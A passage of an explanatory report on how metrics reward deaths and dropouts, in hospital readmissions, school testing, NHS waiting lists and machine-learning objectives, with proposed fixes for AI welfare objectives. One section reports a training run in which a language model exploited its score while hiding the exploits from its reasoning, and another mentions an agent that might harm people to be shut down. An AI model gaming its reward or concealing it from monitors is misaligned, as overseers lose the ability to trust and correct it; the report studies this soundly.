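Since 2012, American hospitals have worked under an incentive similar to that of the hypothetical official who earns credit for closing a clinic. Medicare, the public insurance for Americans aged 65 and over, penalises hospitals when too many of their patients are readmitted within 30 days of going home. A patient who dies at home in that time without being readmitted doesn't count towards the penalty.

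### Hospital readmissions

Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010 because policymakers thought hospitals could avoid many readmissions, according to the Medical Xpress article *Readmissions reduction program may be associated with increase in patient-level mortality* (2018). The program first covered heart failure, heart attacks and pneumonia. By 2018, penalties on hospitals came to nearly $2 billion, medical researcher Robert Yeh said in a quote published by AJMC.

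*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) describes which patients count towards a hospital's readmission rate. Medicare starts with patients who leave hospital alive. It excludes those who transfer to another hospital, leave against medical advice or lack a full year of earlier coverage. It also excludes living patients without 30 days of follow-up, but it keeps patients who died before returning and counts them as not readmitted. Suppose 20 of 100 patients would have come back, a rate of 20%. If one of the 20 dies at home first, the rate is 19%. Deleting that patient's record would give 19.2% (19 of 99), so the death improves the rate by slightly more than the removal test would show.

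Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, looked for extra deaths in 8.3 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. They compared the share of patients who died within 30 days of discharge across four periods of two and a half years, two before the programme was announced and two after.

| Change from the previous period, in percentage points | Before the programme | After the announcement | After penalties began |
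|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | No significant change |

Assuming the same number of patients in each period, heart failure and pneumonia deaths after the announcement exceeded the earlier trend by roughly 11,000. Most of the increase was among patients who died without returning to hospital, as one would expect if hospitals were turning sick people away.

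The best reason for doubt comes from the same study, in which Wadhera and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths within 45 days of *admission*. Counting from admission means that the discharge date doesn't affect the result. If hospitals discharge dying patients earlier, deaths after discharge rise even though nobody dies sooner. Khera and colleagues found some sign of this. Between 2006 and 2014, deaths in hospital from heart failure fell from 4.3% to 3.5%, while deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2%. Combined deaths still rose, but they fell once the researchers adjusted for patients being sicker.

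Khera and colleagues' main objection is that deaths after discharge were already rising before Congress announced the programme, since 2007 for heart failure and since 2006 for pneumonia. They tracked monthly death rates and found no significant change in the trend when the programme was announced or when the penalties began. Readmissions, by contrast, were flat until 2010 and then fell sharply.

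The two studies' results for heart failure are closer than their conclusions suggest. In Khera and colleagues' data, the death rate rose by 0.004 percentage points a month before the announcement and by 0.010 a month after it. The difference could be due to chance, but the top of its margin of error would put the death rate an average of about 0.23 points above trend over the next 30 months, close to Wadhera and colleagues' 0.22. The studies do conflict on pneumonia, where the same calculation gives at most 0.03 points, compared with Wadhera and colleagues' 0.22. The two teams adjusted for patients' health in different ways and disagree about whether pneumonia deaths were already rising.

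Other evidence is mixed too. Khera and colleagues cite a study of a heart failure registry that found more deaths, but object that hospitals had joined the registry voluntarily. They also cite the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress and found no link with deaths. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a study of more than 6 million stays at about 5,000 hospitals found only a weak relationship between changes in readmissions and deaths. Khera and colleagues report that hospitals that cut readmissions also tended to see deaths fall. That comparison would miss harm at hospitals that tried to cut readmissions and failed. A later Australian paper, *Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality*, describes the debate as ongoing.

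So nobody knows whether the programme caused extra deaths. The readmission rate is a flawed measure either way, because it would have looked equally good whether or not more patients died. Researchers on both sides had to get their evidence from death records, which don't affect the penalty.

### Pupils missing on test day

A school's average score rises when a pupil below the average misses the test. According to Education Week (2006), the economist David Figlio studied 41,803 incidents in which two pupils were suspended, across 504 Florida schools. The lower-scoring pupil tended to get the longer suspension throughout the year, but the gap grew substantially during the testing period, and only in grades where the results had consequences for the school. Differences in blame might explain a year-round gap, but they don't obviously explain why it grew around the test.

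In El Paso, Texas, superintendent Lorenzo García deliberately kept hundreds of 10th-graders from taking the test that decided their schools' ratings, the Associated Press reported in *Texas test scandal ex-school chief gets 3.5 years* (2012). At least two schools promoted pupils straight from 9th grade to 11th, and Education Week (2013) reported that staff encouraged others to drop out. The Texas Tribune (2012) lists further allegations, including that administrators added or deleted credits to change pupils' grade levels and sent truant officers to tell pupils to stay at home on test days.

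One school, Bowie High, went from "failing" to "academically acceptable". García collected more than $56,000 in bonuses and two nominations for Texas superintendent of the year, according to South Carolina Public Radio (2013), before a school counsellor's complaint helped to expose the scheme. The Texas Observer reported that the district had also bought software that used practice scores to predict each pupil's chance of passing. Teachers could use such predictions to find pupils who needed help, but they also show whose absence would raise the pass rate.

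Evidence from Chile suggests that weak pupils can go missing from a school's test results without a conspiracy to exclude them. Results on the national test can affect teachers' bonuses and lead to a school's closure. In *Beyond Exclusion*, Bennett, Neilson and Rojas Souyet (2026) used daily attendance records from 2011 to 2017 to compare test days with ordinary days. Among second-graders, the test lowered attendance by about 7 percentage points for weak pupils and raised it by about 3 points for stronger ones. Overall attendance rose slightly, so the official figures showed no problem. By sixth grade, the test no longer lowered weak pupils' attendance.

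A trial version of the test, which had no consequences, did not affect attendance, so fear of exams is an unlikely explanation. Bennett and colleagues suspect that weaker young pupils stayed away because some teachers promised prizes or good grades if the school scored well. Stronger pupils were also more likely to know the date of the test. A school's average can therefore rise partly because stronger pupils make sure to attend.

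### Waiting lists in England

The National Health Service (NHS) in England publishes a monthly count of referrals for planned hospital treatment that has not yet started. The count was 7.37 million in August 2026 (Turner, 2026, *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million*). One person can have several referrals, or "pathways". A pathway leaves the count when the hospital treats the patient, removes them from the list or learns that they have died. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) lists death before treatment among the reasons for recording a pathway as "completed".

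*Tens of thousands of people die each year after waiting too long* (2026), by the news site Hyphen, reported, using freedom of information requests, that 127 hospital trusts removed 79,130 names from waiting lists because of a death in the year to August 2025. In 28,908 cases the patient had waited more than 18 weeks. NHS England replied that many of the deaths were probably unrelated to the condition awaiting treatment, and that a patient waiting for several treatments can be counted more than once. Deaths also don't explain why the list has been shrinking, because they occur every year and the number after long waits was 5.5% lower than the year before.

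Far more people leave the list for reasons that the monthly figures don't record. NHS England calculates these "unreported removals" as a remainder:

unreported removals = list at the start + new referrals − completed pathways − list at the end

In the year to March 2026, 21.8 million pathways left the NHS waiting list, including 3.18 million unreported removals, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's page *NHS* (2026). Watson and Fisher (2025) point out in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* that the list shrank by about 30,000 between April and May 2025, even though hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals in May. Unreported removals help to explain this drop.

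NHS England defends the removals by saying that most of these patients did receive care, but the hospital recorded it too late. It knows the reason for only 113,000 removals in 2025, a few per cent of the total, and in 49% of those the patient had started treatment. It also matched removals to hospital records and found some activity for at least 73%. It found none for up to 27%, perhaps 860,000 pathways a year, though the matching misses some care.

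The government also pays for removals. In 2025–26 it gave hospitals £33 for every waiting-time "clock" they stopped above an agreed baseline, as part of a drive to check, or "validate", the lists. The payments came to £32.5 million, according to official answers in *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), a record that accompanied an opposition MP's complaint to the statistics regulator. At £33 each, that would cover nearly a million clock stops above the baseline. The health department said it did not hold figures on how many pathways validation had removed.

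Managers also had a target to meet, which gave them another reason to remove long waits from the list. The government wanted 65% of patients to be within 18 weeks by March 2026. In December 2025, 61.5% of the 7.29 million waits on the list were within that limit. Closing about 390,000 of the longest waits would have been enough to reach 65%, even if the patients had not been treated. The NHS met the target, but experts attributed most of March's improvement to a record spike in unreported removals, according to *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* in the health managers' journal HSJ.

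None of this proves that hospitals cheated. Unreported removals made up 17% of all removals before the pandemic and have averaged 14% since 2021, so they are not new. Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall* found nothing unusual about these removals in the previous November, when the list dropped by 87,000 and the press suspected validation. Sky News attributed nearly a fifth of the improvement under the Labour government to non-clinical activity, which leaves most of it to other causes. But a normal rate of removal doesn't show that the people removed no longer needed treatment, and the Office for Statistics Regulation has confirmed that the published figures can't show whether they still did.

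### Five routes out of the count

None of these cases offers evidence that an institution wanted anyone dead. People can also drop out of a figure because someone withholds help, excludes them, reclassifies them, moves them or loses their records. Each of these can happen deliberately or by accident.

Withheld help is the hardest to detect. *Impact of pay-for-performance on hospital readmissions in Lebanon* reports that some hospitals may have refused to take patients back when Lebanon tied hospital payments to readmissions. According to the study, this is unlikely to have mattered much, but the health ministry has no data to check. Poor patients may also stay away even when no one refuses them. In *Hospital readmission following acute illness among children 2–23 months old*, which followed children in Africa and South Asia after they left hospital, there were 13.8 readmissions for every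 death among children who were not wasted (dangerously thin), but only 2.2 among the severely malnourished. A low readmission rate is therefore least reliable as a sign of good care for the children in most danger.

Records can disappear on a large scale. Since November 2025 the NHS has removed nearly 830,000 people from family doctors' lists as "ghost patients" who may have moved away, according to Pye (2026), in *Stop list GP cleansing until impact is independently reviewed, say doctors*. Some unbooked hospital referrals drop off a separate list automatically after 180 days, Watson and Fisher found. Two hospital trusts submitted no waiting-list data at all for June 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data June 2026* (2026).

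| Route | Deliberate or suspected | Possible without intent |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld help | A hospital refuses to readmit a patient | A sick child never gets back to hospital |
| Exclusion | Truant officers tell weak pupils to stay at home | A missed first appointment cancels a referral |
| Reclassification | A school moves a pupil from 9th grade to 11th | A death counts as a completed pathway |
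| Relocation | A district sends weak pupils to charter schools | A family doctor's list drops someone wrongly thought to have moved |
| Lost records | None documented in these cases | Software deletes a referral after 180 days |

El Paso is the only case here in which a court established intent. The evidence from Florida and Chile shows that the stakes changed what happened to weak pupils, but a head teacher who suspends a difficult child for longer in test week may not have thought about the average. Some cases are in between. Other Texas border districts had policies that kept pupils arriving from Mexico out of 10th grade, according to the Texas Observer's *El Paso ISD-Style Cheating Concerns Spread to More Border School Districts*. Prosecutors can deal with an official like García, but they can't do much about software or a policy that staff apply in good faith, so in those cases someone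 has to change the measure.

### Which repairs worked

Medicare was already publishing hospitals' death rates alongside their readmission rates while researchers were arguing about the programme. This helps patients and journalists, but a hospital's death rate does not affect its readmission penalty. *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization* also explains that the death rate covers the 30 days from admission, while the readmission rate covers the 30 days from discharge. If a patient goes home on day 5 and dies on day 33 without being readmitted, neither rate counts the death. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission recommended counting all deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge, which would include this one.

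A single outcome can cover both readmission and death. A Swedish study of support for older patients going home, *Safe homecoming intervention after hospital discharge*, reports "readmission-free survival", the share of patients who are alive and have not returned to hospital. A death can't improve that figure. The study also reports that after 90 days, 20% of the supported patients had been readmitted and 12% had died, compared with 34% and 17% of similar patients without the support. The difference in deaths could be chance, but the lower readmission rate clearly didn't come from extra deaths. The combined outcome has the same weakness as a theta of 1, because a hospital gets no credit for readmitting someone in time to save their life.

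Florida's education department replied to Figlio that since 2002 it had rewarded schools for improvement instead of overall performance. But schools can still benefit when their weakest pupils are absent, because a school whose average rises from 60 to 65 without them counts as improved. Measuring each pupil's own progress would be better, but a school could still gain by losing pupils who were likely to make little progress.

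Chile has tried several fixes. Between 2005 and 2007 it marked scores as unrepresentative when the absent pupils had worse grades than those who sat the test. Officials reportedly stopped after head teachers protested that weak pupils would have stayed away anyway. In 2011 officials found that about half of the certificates exempting disabled pupils' scores broke the rules. They began checking the certificates in 2012, and exemptions fell. But Bennett and colleagues still found the attendance gap among young pupils in later years, whether or not the data included exempt pupils.

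Counting everyone enrolled would remove the reward for absence but would require estimating the missing scores, as Australia does. Bennett and colleagues tested this method on Chilean data and found that it can still be very inaccurate for individual schools, even where it reduces the average bias. American rules instead require schools to test 95% of their pupils, which limits the damage but still lets a school leave out its weakest 5%. Bennett and colleagues warn that a blanket penalty for low attendance could punish many schools where it results from the pupils they teach. They prefer to predict each school's normal attendance and investigate schools that depart from it on test day. Their method flagged about 20% of schools, which were three times as likely as the others to be at risk of closure. A flag justifies an inspection but doesn't prove manipulation.

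In England, the published national series now includes estimates for trusts that send no data, so the list no longer looks shorter when a trust fails to report. In March 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation told NHS England to explain and reduce unreported removals, in *NHS England’s Referral to Treatment RTT* (2026). NHS England has since added these removals to its published figures and planned a study for summer and autumn 2026 of why they happen. The statistics still don't show how many of the people removed had to join the list again. NHS England could find out by following everyone referred in a given month until they had been treated, had died or had left for a stated reason. It already links individual records to hospital activity, which is how it arrived at the 73%.

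## How machine-learning objectives come to reward exit

A machine-learning system's objective can also improve when people die or leave, even if nobody designed the system to reduce poverty. This can happen because of how the program scores the time after a death, because its designers average over current users, or because its data come only from survivors.

### What happens after the end

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) takes actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training changes the agent so that it tends to earn the highest total reward. An episode is one run of the task, such as a game or a patient's treatment. The agent receives no rewards after an episode ends, so the time after that counts as zero.

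Suppose a program chooses treatments for a patient and loses 1 point for every day the patient is in pain. The episode ends when the patient recovers or dies. The program scores −10 if the patient recovers after ten days of pain, but −1 if the patient dies after one day. The designer wanted to relieve pain, but the program scores higher when the patient dies quickly than when the patient recovers slowly. A death on the first day also scores the same as a cure on the first day, just as a sum of poverty gaps falls by the same amount whether a poor person dies or escapes poverty.

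Adding a constant to every day's reward reverses the program's preference:

| Added to each day | Reward per day | Episode ends after 1 day | Episode ends after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +10 |

Adding 2 to each day's reward matters here because longer episodes include the constant more times. If every episode lasted ten days, it would raise every total by 20 and make no difference. But if the addition brings the reward for a day in pain to +1, the program does better by leaving the patient in pain for ten days than by curing them on the first, since a cure also ends the episode. No constant can solve this while recovery and death both count as zero.

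The score for the time after death does the work of a critical level. Suppose the patient lives for t days out of a possible T, each day alive earns r, and each day after death earns c. The total is

r × t + c × (T − t) = c × T + (r − c) × t

The term c × T does not depend on how long the patient lives, so another day of life improves the total only if r is above c. This matches the period-by-period version of critical-level utilitarianism, in which Bruno's early death counted as an improvement. Philosophers argue about where to set the level, but programmers often leave it at zero without noticing that they have chosen one.

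### From a theoretical agent to working robots

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies this effect in AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run AIXI itself. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 100%. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's chance of dying, so a total of 90% means a 10% chance of death.

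They prove that, for an agent that maximizes reward, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if its rewards range from 0 to 1, but seek it if all its rewards are negative. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't normally change what an agent does, but it does here because the reward for being dead stays at zero.

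Martin and colleagues suggested building, as a safety device, an agent that would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They acknowledged that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. One danger is that it might harm people to make them shut it down.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found the same bias in programs that learn by imitating an expert. One network is trained to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's, and the learner is rewarded for actions that the network mistakes for the expert's. A common formula makes every reward positive, so the learner gains by delaying the end of the task. In the paper's example, the expert reaches a goal in two moves. Copying the expert earns about 0.77, while going back to the start once before finishing earns about 1.06. Another common formula makes every reward negative,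 which encourages the learner to end the task early.

This bias can look like skill. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot using an untrained network that rated every action the same. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because the task rewarded staying upright and the formula rewarded every step. On tasks where a robot arm had to act quickly, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. The arm learned quickly once the researchers had the system learn the value of the state after the task ended from the demonstrations, instead of assuming it was zero.

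Later researchers began to check for the problem routinely. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two test tasks, one with a reward of +1 for every step and one with −1. A learner biased towards ending early does well on the second and badly on the first. *LS-IQ* (2023) calculates the value of the final state directly, as its reward per step divided by one minus the discount factor. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, a permanent reward of −1 has a value of −100.

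Programs can learn to improve their score by ending a task in failure, even if nobody shows them how. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), training drove a simulated pendulum out of bounds, which ended the episode and stopped the penalties. *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (2023) describes a pendulum task in which the evaluation stops early if nothing moves. Applying no force then scores better than balancing the pendulum, because balancing takes many steps and each step adds a penalty.

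The usual fix depends on whether the designer wants the episode to end. The 2023 pendulum paper suggests adding a constant to the reward at every step. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State* (2023) proposes deliberately assigning a low value to whatever follows the end. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which robots "stay alive" to collect positive rewards and never finish the job. It also describes an earlier method that makes every reward negative so that robots score higher by finishing. None of these fixes is enough for the patient, whose episode can end in recovery or death, so the program needs to score those two endings differently.

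The same problem can arise when nobody writes down a reward and the system instead learns one from people's choices between pairs of recordings, as many systems do. If both recordings are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both totals by the same amount, so the constant can't be inferred from people's choices. Yet it can determine whether the program seeks or avoids an ending. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) compared two ways of using what a program had learned from such choices. In 1,080 training runs, two facts strongly predicted which would do better: whether the program could earn a positive total by going round in a loop, and whether the best behaviour was to finish.

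### Users who give up

Companies usually train a speech recognizer to make as few errors as possible, on average, for the people who use it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, examined what happens when people with high error rates stop using such a service. In their model, the size of each group of users changes from round to round:

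users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

The share who stay falls as the group's error rate rises. In the simplest case, it is one minus the error rate.

Suppose two groups have 5,000 users each, and the recognizer gets 10% of the first group's requests wrong and 50% of the second's, for an average of 30%. Each round, each group loses a share of its users equal to its error rate and gains 1,000 new ones. After one round, the groups have 5,500 and 3,500 users, and the average error rate is 25.6%. They eventually settle at 10,000 and 2,000, with an average of 16.7%. The average error rate has almost halved, although the recognizer works no better for anyone.

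Retraining can make things worse because the next version of the recognizer learns mostly from the first group. It may then make more errors for the second group, and more of them leave. Hashimoto and colleagues show that this can happen even to groups that start out equal. In their simulation, two groups of 1,000 users began with similar accuracy, but by chance slightly fewer people from one group stayed. After 500 rounds, that group had almost disappeared from the data, and the program served it badly.

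A simpler example from Hashimoto and colleagues shows why equality can be unstable. One group wants the answer −1, the other wants 1, and the service has to give everyone the same number. If the groups are equal in size, minimizing the average squared error gives 0, which suits both equally. But if one group becomes slightly larger, the answer moves towards it, and more of the other group leave. Under the example's rule for leaving, the service ends up giving one group exactly what it wants.

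Their remedy is distributionally robust optimization, which trains the program to minimize the highest average error that any weighting of the users could produce, within a limit on how uneven the weights can be. In practice, training ignores users whose errors are below a threshold and gives extra weight to the largest errors. The company doesn't need to know which group each user belongs to, but it has to assume a minimum share for the smallest group. In the simulation, this method kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%, whereas with ordinary training it fell sharply after about 300 rounds in most runs.

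Hashimoto and colleagues also asked 1,000 online workers to retype ten tweets each using an autocomplete system. Some workers received tweets in African-American English and others in Standard American English. The workers then rated the system from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. For the African-American English tweets, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of workers who said they would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard American English tweets.

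The result is encouraging but indirect. A live experiment would have been too expensive, so the researchers put the workers' answers into their model instead of observing whether people left a real service. They also assigned each worker a dialect, which the worker may not have spoken.

Worst-case training protects only people who are still in the data. In the example with two groups, the highest error rate of any group falls from 50% to 10% when the second group stops using the service. A company judged on that rate would therefore benefit from the second group's departure, as it would under maximin. Hashimoto and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every group stays above the minimum share, and they say no algorithm can protect a group that has almost vanished from the data. They also warn that corrupted data can look like a badly served minority, and advise against using the method for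 loan or admissions decisions.

Other fairness rules have the same problem over time. Hashimoto and colleagues cite work by Liu and others, also from 2018, which found that imposing a fairness rule at one point in time does not ensure fairness later.

### Outcomes recorded only for survivors

A researcher studying how a treatment affects quality of life can question only patients who are still alive. Statisticians call this problem truncation by death. It differs from ordinary missing data because a patient who has moved away still has a quality of life that someone could measure, but a patient who has died does not.

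Suppose doctors could observe the same 100 patients with and without a treatment, and score their quality of life from 0 to 100.

| Patients | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Alive, score 75 | Alive, score 70 |
| 20 | Alive, score 40 | Dead |
| 20 | Dead | Dead |
| Average among survivors | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Average if death scores 0 | 53.0 | 42.0 |

The treatment helps 80 people and harms nobody, but it lowers the average among survivors because it saves 20 people who remain in poor health. A program trained to raise that average would learn to withhold the treatment.

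The survivor average causal effect avoids this bias by comparing only people who would survive with or without the treatment. In the example, these are the first 60 patients, and the effect is a gain of 5 points. Researchers can't identify these people in real data, because a treated patient who survives might have died without treatment. Even if researchers could assume that the treatment never kills anyone, they would know only that 60 of the 80 treated survivors would have lived anyway. The effect could be anything from a loss of 6.7 points to a gain of 5, depending on which 60 they are.

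Estimating this effect answers a reasonable medical question, but using it as the objective for a program that chooses treatments would be dangerous. Saving the second group of patients does not increase it. A treatment would look just as good if it killed 20 people who would otherwise have lived and raised by 5 points the scores of those who would survive either way. A treatment policy trained only on patients who would survive any treatment it chose would not be rewarded for saving anyone else.

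A composite outcome gives the dead a score and includes them in the average. If death is scored at 0, the average is 53 with the treatment and 42 without it. The treatment has the higher average at any score for death below 55, but if the designer chose 60, the program would again learn to withhold the treatment.

Survivors' data can also make danger look smaller than it is. Martin and colleagues proved that, as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of dying on its current course falls towards zero, even if the true risk stays the same. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its environment is safe or that each step carries a 10% risk of death. After surviving 20 steps, it puts the chance that the environment is dangerous at about 11%, and its estimate of the risk at the next step falls from 5% to 1.1%. This estimate is reasonable given what the agent has observed, but if the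 environment is dangerous, the proof would be the agent's own death, which it can't observe. A hospital can avoid this mistake by training its programs on the records of patients who died as well as those who lived.

### AI systems that set taxes

Some researchers have given programs an explicit welfare objective. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a program to set taxes in a simulated economy while simulated workers learned how to respond. In a simple economy, the program found the tax policy that economic theory recommends. In more complex ones, it achieved higher total welfare and a better balance between equality and productivity than the comparison policies, although the workers learned to game the taxes.

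The workers in these economies can't die or emigrate, but one of the program's objectives would improve if the poorest did. That objective multiplies total income by an equality score, which is one minus the Gini index. The ten people from the earlier example have a total income of 160 and an equality score of 0.64, which gives 102. If the person with an income of 2 dies, total income falls to 158, but the equality score rises to 0.70 and the product to 110. Raising that person's income to 12 would give 120. Like the headcount ratio, this objective ranks an escape from poverty first, death second and continued poverty last.

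*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) applies the same method to policy during the Covid-19 pandemic. People can die in the simulation, and their deaths count against the program. The paper describes the work as a proof of concept and does not endorse using the resulting policies in practice.

Researchers have since tried language models as tax planners. Even if a language model is more capable, a good result in a simulation that nobody can leave gives no information about what the planner would do in a country where people can leave.

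### Models that exploit their scores

A flawed objective does more damage when a system is good at finding unexpected ways to raise its score. In October 2026, Google published evidence of a language model finding such ways during training.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, that penalized what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs that the model was exploiting its score rose by 26% during the run, while its use of words associated with doing so fell by 61%. The share of exploits it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its exploits about as often as before.

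If the number of exploits also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the problem by reading the model's reasoning would have thought it was shrinking, because many of the exploits no longer appeared there.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

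None of this evidence involves a model harming people to improve a welfare figure. The incentives in this section's examples would remain even if models cheated less. The speech recognizer's error rate fell without any program searching for a loophole, and a program trained on survivors' quality of life would withhold the treatment because its objective rewards doing so.

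## Which corrections work in an AI system's objective

Suppose a government gives an AI system a budget and tells it to reduce poverty among 1,000 people. Of the 200 who are poor, 40 will die this year unless someone helps them. The budget will pay for one of two programmes. Cash grants would lift 30 of the other 160 over the poverty line. A clinic would prevent 30 of the deaths but leave everyone's income unchanged.

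| At the end of the year | No action | Cash | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive | 960 | 960 | 990 |
| Poor people | 160 | 130 | 190 |
| Headcount ratio | 16.7% | 13.5% | 19.2% |

A system that minimizes the headcount ratio would choose cash, which is reasonable. But the clinic scores worse than doing nothing. If the clinic were the only programme on offer, the system would leave the money unspent, 40 people would die, and the ratio would fall from 20% to 16.7%.

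The result changes if someone lists the 1,000 people at the start and tracks each of them over the next ten years. The penalty is theta for every year a listed person spends in poverty and 1 for every year a listed person is dead. For simplicity, this example assumes that the deaths happen just before the ten years begin, that nobody else dies, that incomes don't change again, and that the people saved by the clinic stay poor.

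| Over ten years | No action | Cash | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty-years | 1,600 | 1,300 | 1,900 |
| Years of life lost | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Total loss at a theta of 0.75 | 1,600 | 1,375 | 1,525 |
| Gain over no action | – | 300 × theta | 300 × (1 − theta) |

Both programmes now rank above doing nothing at any theta between 0 and 1. Cash ranks first only if theta is above 0.5, which is the bottom of the range that Decerf and colleagues drew from their survey.

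The number of years the account covers can matter as much as theta. Suppose it covers 30 years, the clinic's patients live throughout, and the grants keep people out of poverty for only ten. The clinic is then worth 900 × (1 − theta), and cash scores higher only if theta is above 0.75.

### PALE as a target

Poverty-adjusted life expectancy (PALE) also combines poverty with early death, and it doesn't require a list of names. It works well as a yearly report. The World Bank presents it as a summary of the losses from poverty and mortality in a given period, and Baland and colleagues warn that it is neither a forecast nor a record of how any actual generation lives. That limitation becomes dangerous when an AI system is trying to raise PALE.

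The following calculation is this report's own and uses Baland and colleagues' formula. If 1 person in 60 dies each year, whatever their age or income, life expectancy is 60 years. If 20% of people are poor and theta is 0.75, PALE is 60 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.2), or 51 years.

Now suppose that half the poor die in a single year, on top of the usual deaths. The death rate rises from 1.7% to 11.7%. A newborn who faced that rate for life could expect to live 8.6 years, so PALE drops to about 7. The next year, the death rate returns to normal and life expectancy is 60 again. But only 10 of every 90 survivors are poor, so the headcount ratio is 11.1% and PALE is 55.

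A system scored on the final year gains 4 years from the deaths. A system scored on the sum of the yearly figures loses about 44 in the year of the deaths and gains 4 in each later year, so it has a net gain after 11 years. This assumes poverty stays at the lower level. If births or falling incomes soon brought it back to 20%, the sum would never recover. Discounting also delays the net gain, and a discount rate above about 9% a year prevents it.

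Baland and colleagues claim that PALE avoids the mortality paradox. This is true when they compare stationary populations, because if poor people keep dying young, life expectancy stays low and so does the index. The claim isn't true for a population that goes through a wave of deaths and then returns to normal.

Generated Deprivation has the same weakness, because it counts all the lost years in the year of the deaths. Inherited Deprivation does better. If all the victims were under its age threshold, it would rise from 20% to 23.3% after the deaths and stay high until they would have reached that age. But it responds slowly to good policy. In a simulation by Baland and colleagues, the yearly death rate falls permanently from 2% to 1% at every age. Generated Deprivation drops at once, but Inherited Deprivation doesn't change that year and then takes decades to adjust, so a system judged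 on it after one year would get no credit for halving the death rate.

A fixed list avoids both problems. If 100 of the 200 poor people on the list die, then in every year that follows the penalty for lost years is 100 higher and the penalty for poverty is 75 lower. The total score is 25 worse after one year and 275 worse after 11, and it never recovers.

### Who is on the list, and who has gone missing

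The list protects only the people on it, so someone other than the system has to draw it up before the system acts. A system that could choose who was on the list would leave out people likely to die or stay poor, as schools did with weak pupils before a test. Immigrants can join new lists as they arrive, with a separate account for each list.

People who disappear are harder to handle. If the objective drops them, losing a poor person's file improves the score. If it counts them as dead, it rewards keeping good records, but also rewards stopping people from emigrating to a better life. If it keeps them at their last known status, the system can raise someone above the poverty line for a month, then lose track of them and still count them as above it.

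Checking a random sample of the missing people works better. Suppose 50 people have gone missing and an independent agency traces 10 of them, chosen at random. If it finds 4 dead, 5 poor and 1 not poor, the account records the 50 as 20 dead, 25 poor and 5 not poor. A sample of 10 is too small for an accurate estimate, but the system can't gain by losing track of particular people unless it can also predict whom the agency will fail to find.

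The objective also has to stop counting after some final year, so a patient's death the next day doesn't lower the score. The same fault leads reinforcement-learning programs to seek or avoid the end of an episode. To correct it, the designer can add the years that each survivor can still expect to live, using life tables from outside the system. Those tables should reflect people's health at the end of the final year, or the system could let their health decline during that year without penalty.

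### Incomes for the dead

Assigning the dead an income keeps them in the poverty rate, but some versions are easy to exploit. According to Lefebvre and colleagues, Kanbur and Mukherjee require that the assigned income rise with the person's past income, never exceed it, and not make someone poor who was not poor when alive.

With past incomes, the headcount ratio in the example is 20% with no action, 17% with cash and 20% with the clinic. Deaths no longer improve the ratio, but preventing them doesn't improve it either. The system can also lower the ratio cheaply by paying 30 of the 40 dying patients enough to cross the poverty line in their last month, because they count as non-poor from then on. The ratio then falls to 17%, the same as if 30 survivors had escaped poverty for good. Using incomes from before the system started would prevent this.

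Giving the dead the same range of incomes as survivors from their group is the better method for a statistician, but it is worse as a target for an AI system. Each survivor then also represents some of the dead. If none of the 200 poor people die, the system has to lift all 200 over the poverty line to bring the rate to zero. If 100 die, lifting the other 100 is enough, at half the cost, because the method assumes that the dead would have escaped poverty too.

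The welfare-neutral income works best, provided the measure reflects the depth of poverty. If every poor person in the example has a gap of 0.4 and each dead person has the Belgian figure of 0.97, the average gap is 0.103 with no action, 0.091 with cash and 0.086 with the clinic, so both programmes beat inaction. The system can't change the result by altering anyone's past income, but it could do so by re-estimating the formula that links income to welfare, so the designer should lock the formula in advance.

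### Theta and the poverty line

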